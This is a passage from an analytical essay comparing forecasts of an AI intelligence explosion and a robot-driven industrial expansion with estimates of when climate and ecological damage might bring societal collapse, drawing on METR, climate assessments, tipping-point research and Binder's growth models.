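The November forecasts are not fully independent. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the biggest reason for its change, and Patel cites the same report. If the redacted evidence turned out to be weaker than METR thinks, several of these dates would move later.

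The group's own model had also given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November, even with the most aggressive settings. The group updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median one reached a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. But a model that gave METR's estimate so little chance may be wrong, in which case the few simulations that fit are a poor guide to what comes next. The group says it is still unsure what the model got wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

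Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. People with excellent records of predicting world events underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so too. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and adding up to a year to their six-month predictions would have made them fairly accurate. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, another group of forecasters got the 2025 benchmark scores about right. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

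Longer-term forecasts have erred in the opposite direction, as Good's guess of 1978 shows. A record of accurately predicting next year's benchmark results is also only modest evidence about an intelligence explosion, which nobody has observed.

### What sceptics say now

Erdil accepts that AI is advancing quickly, but he doubts that a company with a fixed stock of computers and data could multiply its progress many times over through software alone. He puts the chance of that at 10–20% over the next three years. METR's result doesn't refute him, because Anthropic's stock of computers was growing throughout. The result does make it hard to maintain the older sceptical view that AI helps with programming but makes no real difference to the pace of AI research.

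Other critics question whether AI can do the important part of the research. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses one of them, Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work lies in turning a vague idea of intelligence into something measurable that an AI system can't cheat. Patel replies that researchers already have such measures, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

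AI's progress in mathematics supports him up to a point. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord objects that there is little sign of AI producing profound new questions in mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies mostly need methods that work, and can do without deep theory. His answer is persuasive for improvements to existing models, but less so if superintelligence requires an idea as new as the ones Ord has in mind.

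In a study Patel commissioned, better training data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and more synthetic text, work that AI researchers, human or artificial, can do without expertise in other fields. The result is therefore weaker support than it seems for sceptics who think data will run short.

Another reader told Patel that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agreed. He said current models remain worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He expects artificial researchers to fix such weaknesses within about a year of matching the best human researchers. METR's data can't test this, because they mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

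## When climate and ecological damage might bring collapse

METR's report changed forecasts of *A* within weeks, but nobody has a comparable measurement for *C*, the number of years until collapse. People who give a date for collapse are often dating a missed climate target or the start of an irreversible change. These can happen in different years, and societies may fail long afterwards or never. Scientists can date a missed target to within a year or two and know very roughly how much warming sets off irreversible changes, but they have no reliable way to date a collapse.

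### Missing the 1.5°C target

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try for 1.5°C. Warming averaged about 1.47°C in the first nine months of 2026, according to *State of the climate in 2026* (2026), a press release from the United Nations' weather agency, WMO. Natural swings such as El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, make individual years warmer or cooler, so scientists also estimate human-caused warming separately. It was 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by about 0.27°C a decade, according to IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), a yearly update of the main climate indicators. At current emissions, human-caused warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030.

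The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming reaches a given limit. For 1.5°C it is now 150 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That is less than four years' worth of emissions at the 2026 rate of about 43 billion tonnes a year. The IGCC scientists estimated a smaller budget of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, which leaves about two years' worth by the end of the year.

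The difference between 2029 and 2030 doesn't matter much, because a small revision to the budget can offset a whole year of emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the 130 billion tonne figure is the same as a year earlier, even though people had emitted another 42 billion tonnes, because scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than they expected. For higher limits, last year's budget from the Global Carbon Project allowed 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C, which would last until about 2038 at the present rate, and 1,055 billion for 2°C, which would last until about 2050.

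The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep all their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, Borenstein (2026), in *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’*, reported a United Nations figure of 2.6°C for current policies. Down To Earth's *UN report warns world has entered ‘uncharted territory’* describes another United Nations report, which gives a range of 2.4–3.9°C based on countries' pledges. The top of that range deserves more attention than the 0.2°C difference between the two current-policy figures, because most of the risk of collapse comes from warming that high.

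UNEP's best remaining path peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, the world would have to cut emissions to 18% below their 2025 level by 2030, according to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Present pledges would cut emissions by 5–8%. Each further five years of emissions at today's level raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. That increase would do real harm, but it gives no reason to think that societies would survive a peak of 1.8°C and collapse at 1.9°C.

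### Setting off irreversible changes

Some parts of the Earth system do have thresholds of their own. For each, scientists try to estimate how much warming triggers the change and how long it then takes. The table takes its first set of thresholds and its durations from *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), a review of the evidence by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues. The newer thresholds are from Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, part of a 2025 assessment led by the University of Exeter.

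| System | Threshold, 2022 (range) | Threshold, 2025 | Time the change takes (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | 1.2°C | About 10 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | Around 1.5°C | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | Around 1.5°C | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | Below 2°C, counting deforestation | 100 years (50–200) |
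| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | Around 2.0°C | 50 years (15–300) |

Coral reefs have already passed the central estimate of their tipping point, and the worst bleaching on record ran from 2023 to 2025. *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hundreds of millions of people depend on reefs for their livelihoods. Losing the reefs would be a disaster for many coastal communities, but industrial production has continued as reefs die, so passing a tipping point is not the same as collapse.

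Melting ice sheets could change the world's coastlines, but only slowly. The vulnerable part of West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by roughly 3.3 metres. If it melted over 2,000 years, the sea would rise by under 2 millimetres a year from this source, which is about the average rate of sea-level rise since 1901. At the fastest end of the range, it would add about 66 centimetres a century to the rise from other causes. Cities such as Shanghai and Miami would face enormous costs, but people would have decades to build defences or move. If the world crossed this threshold in 2035, it could be committed to losing its present coastlines and still have a *C* of more than a century.

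The Amazon's threshold is harder to estimate because it depends on deforestation as well as temperature. Cleared land returns less moisture to the air, which dries out the forest downwind. The 2025 estimate is much lower than the 2022 one because only the 2025 one includes deforestation. Brazil and its neighbours could therefore raise the threshold by protecting the forest.

According to *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security*, which the British government published in January 2026, there is a "realistic possibility" (a 40–50% chance, as British intelligence analysts use the phrase) that some critical ecosystems will start to collapse, including South-East Asian reefs and northern conifer forests from 2030, and rainforests and mangroves from 2050. These dates are for the ecosystems, not for the countries that depend on them, partly for food.

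Tipping points can also trigger one another. The 2025 assessment covered 20 such interactions and found most to be destabilising. Most of the systems would also add to warming once they tipped. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that losing the whole Amazon would add about 0.2°C, which is serious but far from runaway warming.

How fast a system tips matters as much as its threshold in determining whether a late rescue could save it. Slow systems, such as the Greenland ice sheet, can tolerate a temporary overshoot, but fast ones, such as coral reefs, tip even if the overshoot is brief. A superintelligence that brought temperatures down in the 2060s might save much of Greenland's ice but be decades too late for most reefs.

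### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm water north near the surface. The water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. If it shut down, north-west Europe would have far colder winters and the tropical rain belts would shift. Modelling for the OECD suggests that a shutdown on top of 2.5°C of warming could remove about half of the land suitable for wheat and maize. Of all the tipping points, an AMOC shutdown is the strongest candidate for bringing *C* close, because the damage would be global and could take only decades.

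*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 meeting of 61 experts, who broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms. They also agreed that about 20 years of direct measurements is too short a record to separate a human-caused decline from natural variation, and that the evidence for total shutdowns in the distant past is less robust than it once seemed.

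Researchers disagree about whether the AMOC has already weakened since 1850. A patch of the North Atlantic has warmed much less than the ocean around it, and some researchers read this as a sign of a weaker current. Others think winds, clouds and air pollution could have produced the same pattern. *The AMOC is weakening* (Caesar, 2026) argues firmly for a decline, on the ground that several kinds of evidence point to one. The argument is reasonable as long as the errors in the different kinds of evidence are independent.

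They also disagreed about whether realistic warming can tip the AMOC at all. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen made the most quoted forecast, that the AMOC would collapse around mid-century, and very likely between 2025 and 2095. They based it on statistical warning signs in sea-surface temperature records, such as slower recovery from small disturbances. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that such methods are not yet fit for real-world use and that false alarms are a significant concern, so the forecast deserves much less weight than the press gives it.

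Climate models don't settle the question either. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 models under extreme conditions and found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened AMOC going in all of them. In the same year Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs that continue past 2100, and the circulation eventually shut down in most of those with high emissions. Many older experiments added unrealistic amounts of fresh water to the model ocean to force a collapse, and the workshop report advises researchers to test the effect of carbon dioxide instead.

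The circulation may not have a fixed warming threshold. Research from Utrecht University, covered in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), suggests that whether it survives could depend on how fast the planet warms. The 2025 estimate of "around 2.0°C" is best read as the point where the risk becomes hard to dismiss, and it can't be used to predict when the circulation would collapse.

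### From damage to collapse

In *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (2022), Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo describe three ways climate damage could cause societies to collapse. Heat, drought and floods could directly destroy the means of feeding and housing people. The social effects of that damage, such as political conflict, could weaken a society's ability to adapt, which leads to more damage. Or climate change could leave a society too weak to survive an unrelated shock, such as a pandemic.

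Steel and colleagues also distinguish how far a collapse might spread. It might be limited to some places while the rest of the world copes. In a "broken world", many cities and national governments fail and others survive with severe shortages. In a global collapse, people abandon virtually all large cities and no working states remain. They complain that scientists rarely study how likely any of these outcomes is.

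Climate damage could most directly cause collapse by reducing the food supply. Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025) estimate that each extra degree of warming reduces the world's food output by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, even when farmers adapt. Warming from 1.4°C to 2.8°C would therefore remove about 170 kilocalories from a supply of nearly 3,000. A loss of that size over 75 years would be bad for the poor, but better seeds and less waste could more than make up for it.

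Warming makes simultaneous harvest failures more likely. *Climate Endgame* cites a study of the four countries that supply 87% of the world's maize exports. The chance that all four lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year is almost zero today, 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. When harvests fail, exporting countries tend to ban exports, as several did in 2008 and 2010, so prices rise by much more than the harvest falls. The study doesn't allow for heat-tolerant varieties, so its 4°C figure is too pessimistic for a date decades away.

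An exceptional El Niño is now testing the world's food and transport systems. WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) describes floods and droughts damaging economies, infrastructure and supply chains, and governments declaring states of emergency. During the great El Niño of 1877–78, famines killed tens of millions of people in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere, while colonial officials in India kept exporting grain. Forecasts and food aid now protect people much better, but the earlier famines suggest that government decisions can matter as much as the severity of the drought.

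Climate's effect on conflict is more uncertain. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues interviewed 11 experts who had disagreed about it. The experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century, and all of them ranked poverty and weak government as more important. They gave a 26% chance that 4°C of warming would substantially increase the risk. The world has had dozens of civil wars at a time without an industrial collapse.

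Nuclear war is one of the few ways moderate warming might lead to a collapse within a few years. India and Pakistan share rivers fed by shrinking glaciers, though nobody can say how much a water crisis would raise the chance of a nuclear war between them. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) calculated that soot from burning cities would block enough sunlight to starve more than two billion people after such a war, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

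Migration alone is a less plausible route to collapse. The World Bank estimated in 2021 that climate change could make up to 216 million people move within their own countries by 2050, about 2% of the world's population. Migration can save lives and keep economies working. It becomes dangerous mainly when governments respond with closed borders and authoritarian politics, which would make it harder to cooperate on other problems.

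A financial failure could spread faster than any of these. Günther Thallinger, a board member of the insurer Allianz, argued in 2025 that once insurers withdraw from a region, banks stop lending there and property loses its value. He thought that at 3°C of warming governments would be unable to cover the losses and the financial system would stop functioning. This forecast is speculative, because governments have bailed out banks and rewritten debts before, and farms and power stations don't disappear when their owners go bankrupt. But a state paying for repeated disasters while its tax revenue shrinks may eventually fail to pay its police.

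A collapse across most of the industrial world would probably require several of these failures at once. Its probability is hard to estimate mainly because it depends on how strongly the failures are connected, and researchers have very little data on that.

### Attempts at a probability

*Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, argues that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change and proposes studying them, starting with extreme heat. It doesn't give a probability of collapse. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29°C. With high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion could by 2070, some of them in nuclear-armed states. The stakes are therefore large, but these figures don't show that those states would fail.

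Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries went further in *Planetary Solvency* (2025), written with scientists at the University of Exeter. Actuaries judge whether an insurer could survive a very bad year, and the institute applied the same thinking to the planet. It classed warming of 2°C by 2050 as "catastrophic", with more than two billion deaths, and 3°C by then as "extreme", with more than four billion. It also warned that world output could fall by half between 2070 and 2090.

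At the present rate of 0.27°C a decade, human-caused warming will reach 2°C in about 2048. Reaching 3°C by 2050 would require warming to speed up to about 0.65°C a decade, so the actuaries' "extreme" case is unlikely, but the world is on course for their "catastrophic" one. The claim that 2°C would kill two billion people is much stronger than the evidence for it, because the actuaries used numbers of deaths to define their categories of severity and didn't derive them from a model of how people would die.

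The forecast for output has a similar weakness. It goes back to *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), in which the actuaries assumed that at some temperature the economy produces nothing, and drew an S-shaped curve to that point. Given that assumption, output must halve somewhere along the curve. They were right that many economic models underestimate the damage by leaving out tipping points and conflict. Their successor report, *Parasol Lost* (2026), warns that warming could reach 2°C sooner because efforts to clean the air are removing pollution that had reflected sunlight.

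The physicists Mauro Bologna and Gerardo Aquino were more pessimistic. In *Deforestation and world population sustainability* (2020), they gave civilisation less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse, which they expected within a few decades. In their model, the population depends on forests, which people cut down, while technology grows at random. People avoid collapse if they learn to capture energy on the scale of a star's output before the forests are too depleted to support them.

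The result depends heavily on that escape route, since a society could also survive by cutting down fewer trees. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that the world has about 4.1 billion hectares of forest and is losing a net 4 million hectares a year, less than half the rate of the 1990s. At that pace, the forests would last about a thousand years.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a tournament in which forecasters with strong records and experts on particular dangers made predictions, argued in teams and revised their answers. The median forecaster estimated a 9% chance, and the median expert a 20% chance, that by 2100 some catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

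If the risk is constant, these answers correspond to about 0.12% and 0.29% a year. The 0.2% used earlier to illustrate how long to wait before launching a superintelligence lies between them. But the answers cover every cause, including AI, so the yearly risk from environmental damage alone should be lower, unless these forecasters are badly wrong about it. They may be, because a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is weak evidence of skill at questions about 2100.

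### Read and Bendell

Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, made the best-known claim of near-certain collapse. In *Deep Adaptation* (2018), he concluded that "near-term social collapse" was inevitable and that people should prepare for it emotionally and practically. He argued that the climate was changing faster than scientific bodies admitted, that feedbacks such as methane from the thawing Arctic might already be out of control, and that political systems had failed to respond for decades.

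In 2020 three scientists and activists, Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt, published a detailed reply to Bendell. They showed that he had relied on claims about Arctic methane that most specialists reject, and had treated tipping points as if crossing one guaranteed crossing the next. Bendell revised the paper that year, making it clearer that it was his own judgement that collapse was inevitable. In *Breaking Together* (2023) he argued that collapse had already begun. This is a loose use of the word, since the world's population and industrial output have kept growing.

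Bendell's political argument has held up better than his climate science. Countries have missed their targets much as he expected. But slow emission cuts could lead to a range of temperatures, and he needed a further argument to show that those temperatures would cause collapse.

The philosopher Rupert Read, who edited a book on deep adaptation with Bendell, set out three futures in *This Civilisation is Finished* (2019): a terminal collapse, a collapse from which a successor civilisation grows, and a rapid, deliberate transformation. He thinks the last is unlikely, but he counts it as the end of this civilisation too, so even a sustainable transition would make his title true. He is nearly certain only that the present way of life will end, which is much easier to defend than the claim that collapse is certain.

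### The case that climate change alone won't end civilisation

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that AI does at 1 in 10. John Halstead, in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), tried several models of direct extinction from climate change and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. Both climate figures rest on judgement, and both concern extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They exclude a collapse from which people recovered after three centuries, even though such a collapse would mean that a singularity had not delivered a sustainable transition in time.

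The arguments behind such numbers apply to collapse better than the numbers themselves do. People already farm and run modern states in climates from Finland's to Singapore's, which differ by far more than 3°C. Farmers feed more than a third of the world's cereals to animals, so there is food to redirect to people in an emergency. Storms, floods and droughts kill far fewer people each year than they did a century ago, although the population has quadrupled, because rich societies can afford warnings, sea walls and imports. The most extreme warming has also become less likely as solar power has become cheaper than coal.

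This is a strong case against the claim that 2.8°C makes collapse inevitable. It is weaker at 4°C, where outdoor work would become deadly for long periods across much of the tropics and simultaneous harvest failures might be normal. It also assumes that societies stay rich and organised enough to adapt, which Steel and colleagues' feedbacks put in doubt.

Considering climate change alone also leaves out its effect on other risks, such as nuclear war. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.5%, in the middle of the range Baum cites, and climate stress raises it by a fifth. Over 50 years, the chance of a war rises from 22% to 26%. That four-point increase is about 40 times Ord's figure for the direct risk from climate change over a whole century. The numbers are invented and not every nuclear war would bring global collapse, but the indirect risk could easily be much larger than the direct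 one. Ord accepts this, and treats climate change as something that also makes other catastrophes more likely.

### What past collapses show

Many past societies broke down during bad weather. As the great Maya cities of the southern lowlands declined, rainfall fell by about half, and by up to 70% in the worst droughts, according to Nicholas Evans and colleagues (2018), who analysed sediment from a lake in Mexico. Drought made collapse more likely but not inevitable, since some northern cities, such as Chichén Itzá, flourished for part of the same dry period.

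Historians have also had to withdraw some famous cases of ecological collapse. Easter Island was long the standard example of a people who cut down their trees and then starved. In 2024, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived there between about 1670 and 1950, and found no sign of a population crash in the 1600s. The population grew steadily until the 1860s, when slave raiders and disease arrived.

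Dagomar Degroot and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers find disasters because they look for them, and study communities that adapted to a changing climate less. Larger datasets help to reduce this bias. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) compiled the lifespans of 324 pre-modern states and found that the risk of ending rose for about the first 200 years and then levelled off. This supports the idea that societies become more fragile with age, as Tainter's theory would suggest. But the end of a state in this dataset may be only a change of dynasty, and the data do not show how many people died.

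Luke Kemp, who led the *Climate Endgame* paper, examined more than 400 societies for *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He found that ordinary people often benefited from a collapse. After the western Roman Empire fell, for example, people grew taller, judging by their skeletons. He doubts that this would happen again. Peasants who stopped paying taxes to Rome still knew how to grow food, but few people in industrial cities do. Some states also now have nuclear weapons.

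History can therefore show how droughts, bad government and war combine, and that collapse usually leaves many survivors, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability of collapse today. No earlier society was global, burned fossil fuels or faced 2.8°C of warming within two centuries, and none had weather satellites or fertiliser factories. Some of these differences make collapse more likely and others less likely, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

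Past collapses also seldom had a clear date. The western Roman Empire took most of a century to break up, and the southern Maya cities emptied over a century or more. An industrial collapse might likewise last decades, but the chance of a technological rescue could end within the first few years. Making advanced chips takes suppliers on several continents and factories that can't tolerate an unreliable power supply. A disrupted world where most people still had enough to eat could lose that ability almost at once, so the *C* that matters for the rescue may come well before what most people would call collapse.

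## How fast AI and nanotechnology could rebuild industry

A superintelligence might design a better battery or a cheaper power station within days, but people or robots would still have to build millions of them. Construction would probably take most of *B*, which in the timing condition is the number of years needed to design remedies and build them at scale. How much AI could shorten *B* depends on how fast it could expand industry, because today's mines, factories and building crews are mostly busy with other work.

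An industrial explosion is a fast expansion of physical production in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe one in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise each of them in real time, and it also plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would double it, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. That move could be slow, because a software engineer may find it difficult to become an electrician, a possibility that an Anthropic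 economic model allows for. All three gains also concern labour alone, and a better crew won't make a steel furnace that already runs day and night produce ten times as much.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories makes the parts for its own machines, so the network as a whole can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to move towards smaller machines because small things are quicker to build, just as bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.

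They expect this to start later than the intelligence explosion. AI companies have plenty of data on how people do office work and research, but data on physical work is expensive to collect. AI research also takes place entirely on computers, so it avoids the accidents and breakages that happen on a building site.

The industrial explosion would also run more slowly. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. Robots take longer because a company needs years to manufacture millions of them after perfecting the design, whereas it can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system at once after training it.

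### From a year to a week

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the robot population would first take to double, assuming today's machinery and unlimited AI to control it. One method uses data on American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of physical capital they used. At that rate, a factory takes about two years to produce value equal to that of its physical capital. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

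The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night and twice as well as an average worker, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would raise the cost and lengthen the payback time to between one and two years. If AI did the planning and design for free, the payback time would fall to about one year.

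Both methods are crude. The first assumes a shampoo factory could make machine tools, and the second values robot labour at wages that would fall as robots multiplied. Forethought also gives two different conclusions, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Growth would then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Based on the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times for each doubling of its growth rate. Such growth follows the kind of equation that von Foerster fitted to human population. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings in the number of robots, *δ* is a third, and the equation takes a population that starts by doubling yearly to infinity after about 4.3 years. Shortly before then, the doubling time would fall to a week, and there would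 be about 140,000 times as many robots as at the start.

Growth could not keep accelerating forever, so Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast a robot economy could double in size. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, which suggests that machines able to sense and act might manage something similar. But fruit flies find their food ready-made, whereas a robot economy would have to mine and refine everything it used. Davidson and Hadshar offer a doubling time of days or weeks as a limit, which makes more sense than treating it as a forecast.

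### What today's production methods allow

Damon Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made a much more detailed estimate. His 2026 series, beginning with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others.

Let *x* be a list of every industry's yearly output. Industries use up *Ax* of it as inputs such as steel and electricity, and *Dx* to replace worn-out equipment. If they all grow at a rate *g*, they also need *gKx* of new equipment, where *K* records how much equipment each unit of output requires. When nobody consumes anything, these uses account for the whole output:

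*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Only one mix of industries can keep growing in step like this, and its *g* is the fastest rate the whole economy can sustain. As a simplified example, suppose a single industry spends 40% of its output on inputs and 10% on replacements, and needs a dollar of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. If it spends the remaining 50% on new equipment, *g* is 0.5 and output doubles every 1.4 years.

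Binder models an economy in which robots and computers replace all human labour but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. With plants running as hard as they could in a national emergency, and with allowances for costlier mining and construction delays, *g* is 0.59 a year and the economy doubles every 1.2 years. If people consume a little under half of the output, compared with about four-fifths today, doubling takes about 2.2 years. The 1.2-year figure is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, but the two aren't independent, because both use American data about how much factories produce with their capital.

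Today's economy couldn't start at that speed, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change industry by industry, holding consumption at its present level. At current working hours, energy output first doubles in 4.3 years, then in another 1.9, then in 1.5. Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. Because of this slow start, even an economy that eventually doubles every year may do little to prevent collapse in its first few years.

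In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder redesigns production for robots, which need no offices and can use cheap machines that wear out quickly. Doubling then takes four to eight months. To reach this figure, he assumes that AI eliminates all the time now spent on permits and paperwork.

The choice of energy has a much larger effect on whether this growth would help the environment. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that an economy using today's fuels can double in about seven months, and one running on electricity from today's solar panels in about 17. After two years, the first would have grown tenfold and the second 2.6-fold, so countries racing one another would be tempted to burn coal and gas. Binder thinks better technology could eventually reverse this. Light solar panels built to last one year instead of 25 could let the energy supply double in ten days to a month,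 but nobody yet makes them at scale.

A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the tables cover what machines can produce, not what their owners will decide to do. RAND expects far less growth. It estimates that yearly growth would average 3.8 percentage points higher with AI that can completely replace human workers than with AI that only assists them. Added to growth of 3%, this would double the economy in about ten years. RAND measures gross domestic product, which can grow much more slowly than physical output if goods become very cheap, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

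Other readers of Binder's series suspect that a shortage of advanced chips would delay the whole expansion. He answers that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. But a cheap part can stop a production line, as carmakers found in 2021, when a chip shortage kept them from building millions of cars. His answer is more convincing for the simpler chips that many robots could use than for the most advanced ones, which depend on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer.

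In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also considers tasks that resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if the freed workers can learn the task and live near where it is done.

### An example with solar panels

Running the world entirely on solar power might take roughly 70 terawatts of panels. The world has about 3 terawatts now and adds about 0.6 a year. The estimate starts from today's average energy use of 18 terawatts. Electric motors and heat pumps waste less than engines and boilers, so 10 terawatts of electricity might do the same work, and a panel produces about a seventh of its rated power when averaged over nights and seasons.

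If yearly production starts at *P* and doubles every *T* years, the total built after *t* years is

*PT*(2^(*t*/*T*) − 1) / ln 2

Setting this equal to the missing 67 terawatts gives the time to finish:

| Production doubles every | Doublings needed | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 112 |
| 3 years | 4.7 | 14 |
| 2 years | 5.3 | 11 |
| 1 year | 6.3 | 6 |
| 4 months | 7.9 | 3 |

Solar production has doubled about every three years since 2010, so an industrial explosion would speed up growth that is already happening. If the present trend continued, the panels would be ready in early 2041. If production instead began doubling yearly at the end of 2030, they would be ready in late 2035, about five years sooner. If robots then needed four years to get going, as Binder's transition suggests, the gain would be less than three years.

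The gain is much larger for industries that have barely begun. A thousandfold expansion, like the one climate models assume for carbon removal, would take 30 years at solar's pace and 10 years if capacity doubled every year.

The example also leaves out a lot of necessary equipment, including storage to provide solar power at night, power lines to carry it to cities, and replacements for the furnaces and vehicles that burn fuel.

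### Why past changes took longer

Energy systems have usually changed over generations. According to the energy historian Vaclav Smil, coal supplied 5% of the world's energy in 1840 and half by about 1900. *Explosive growth from substitution* credits coal and steam with freeing the British economy from its dependence on land. Binder expects robots to similarly remove the limit set by the number of workers, but Britain's change took many decades.

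Electric motors show one reason for such delays. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1900 motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about another 20 years to reach half. Owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with a motor unless they also redesigned the whole factory, and many waited until the old one wore out. AI could plan the redesign much faster, but owners whose factories still made money would have the same reason to wait.

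Industry has grown faster in emergencies. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years with human workers. They did it partly by converting car plants, and the government bought everything they made. A doubling time of one year is therefore credible for a single product that a powerful government badly wants. It is less certain for the whole economy, which cannot grow by converting plants from other industries.

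Permits and grid connections are harder to speed up with robots. A typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied to connect to the grid about five years earlier. Developers proposed SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it in 2023. New mines take about 16 years on average from discovery to production, and exploration, studies and approvals take up most of that time. AI could do much of the work on the studies, but neighbours' objections would still have to be resolved, in court if necessary.

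Governments can remove these delays when they want to. In 2022, after losing Russian gas, Germany built its first terminal for imported liquefied gas in about 200 days. A government might speed up emergency climate projects in the same way, but some of the rules it would suspend protect the forests and rivers that those projects are meant to save.

Binder argues that regulation can't stop an industrial explosion for long, because the work would move somewhere that allowed it and everyone else would fall behind. This is a good argument about total output, but it applies less well to a sustainable transition. A country that welcomes robot factories can export solar panels, but it can't run a power line across another country's farmland.

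Binder's argument about minerals is stronger. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases slow growth very little. Falling ore quality matters most for copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today, and would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Manufacturers could use aluminium instead in most electrical equipment. However, Binder's calculation deals more with the cost of a mine than with the years it takes to open one.

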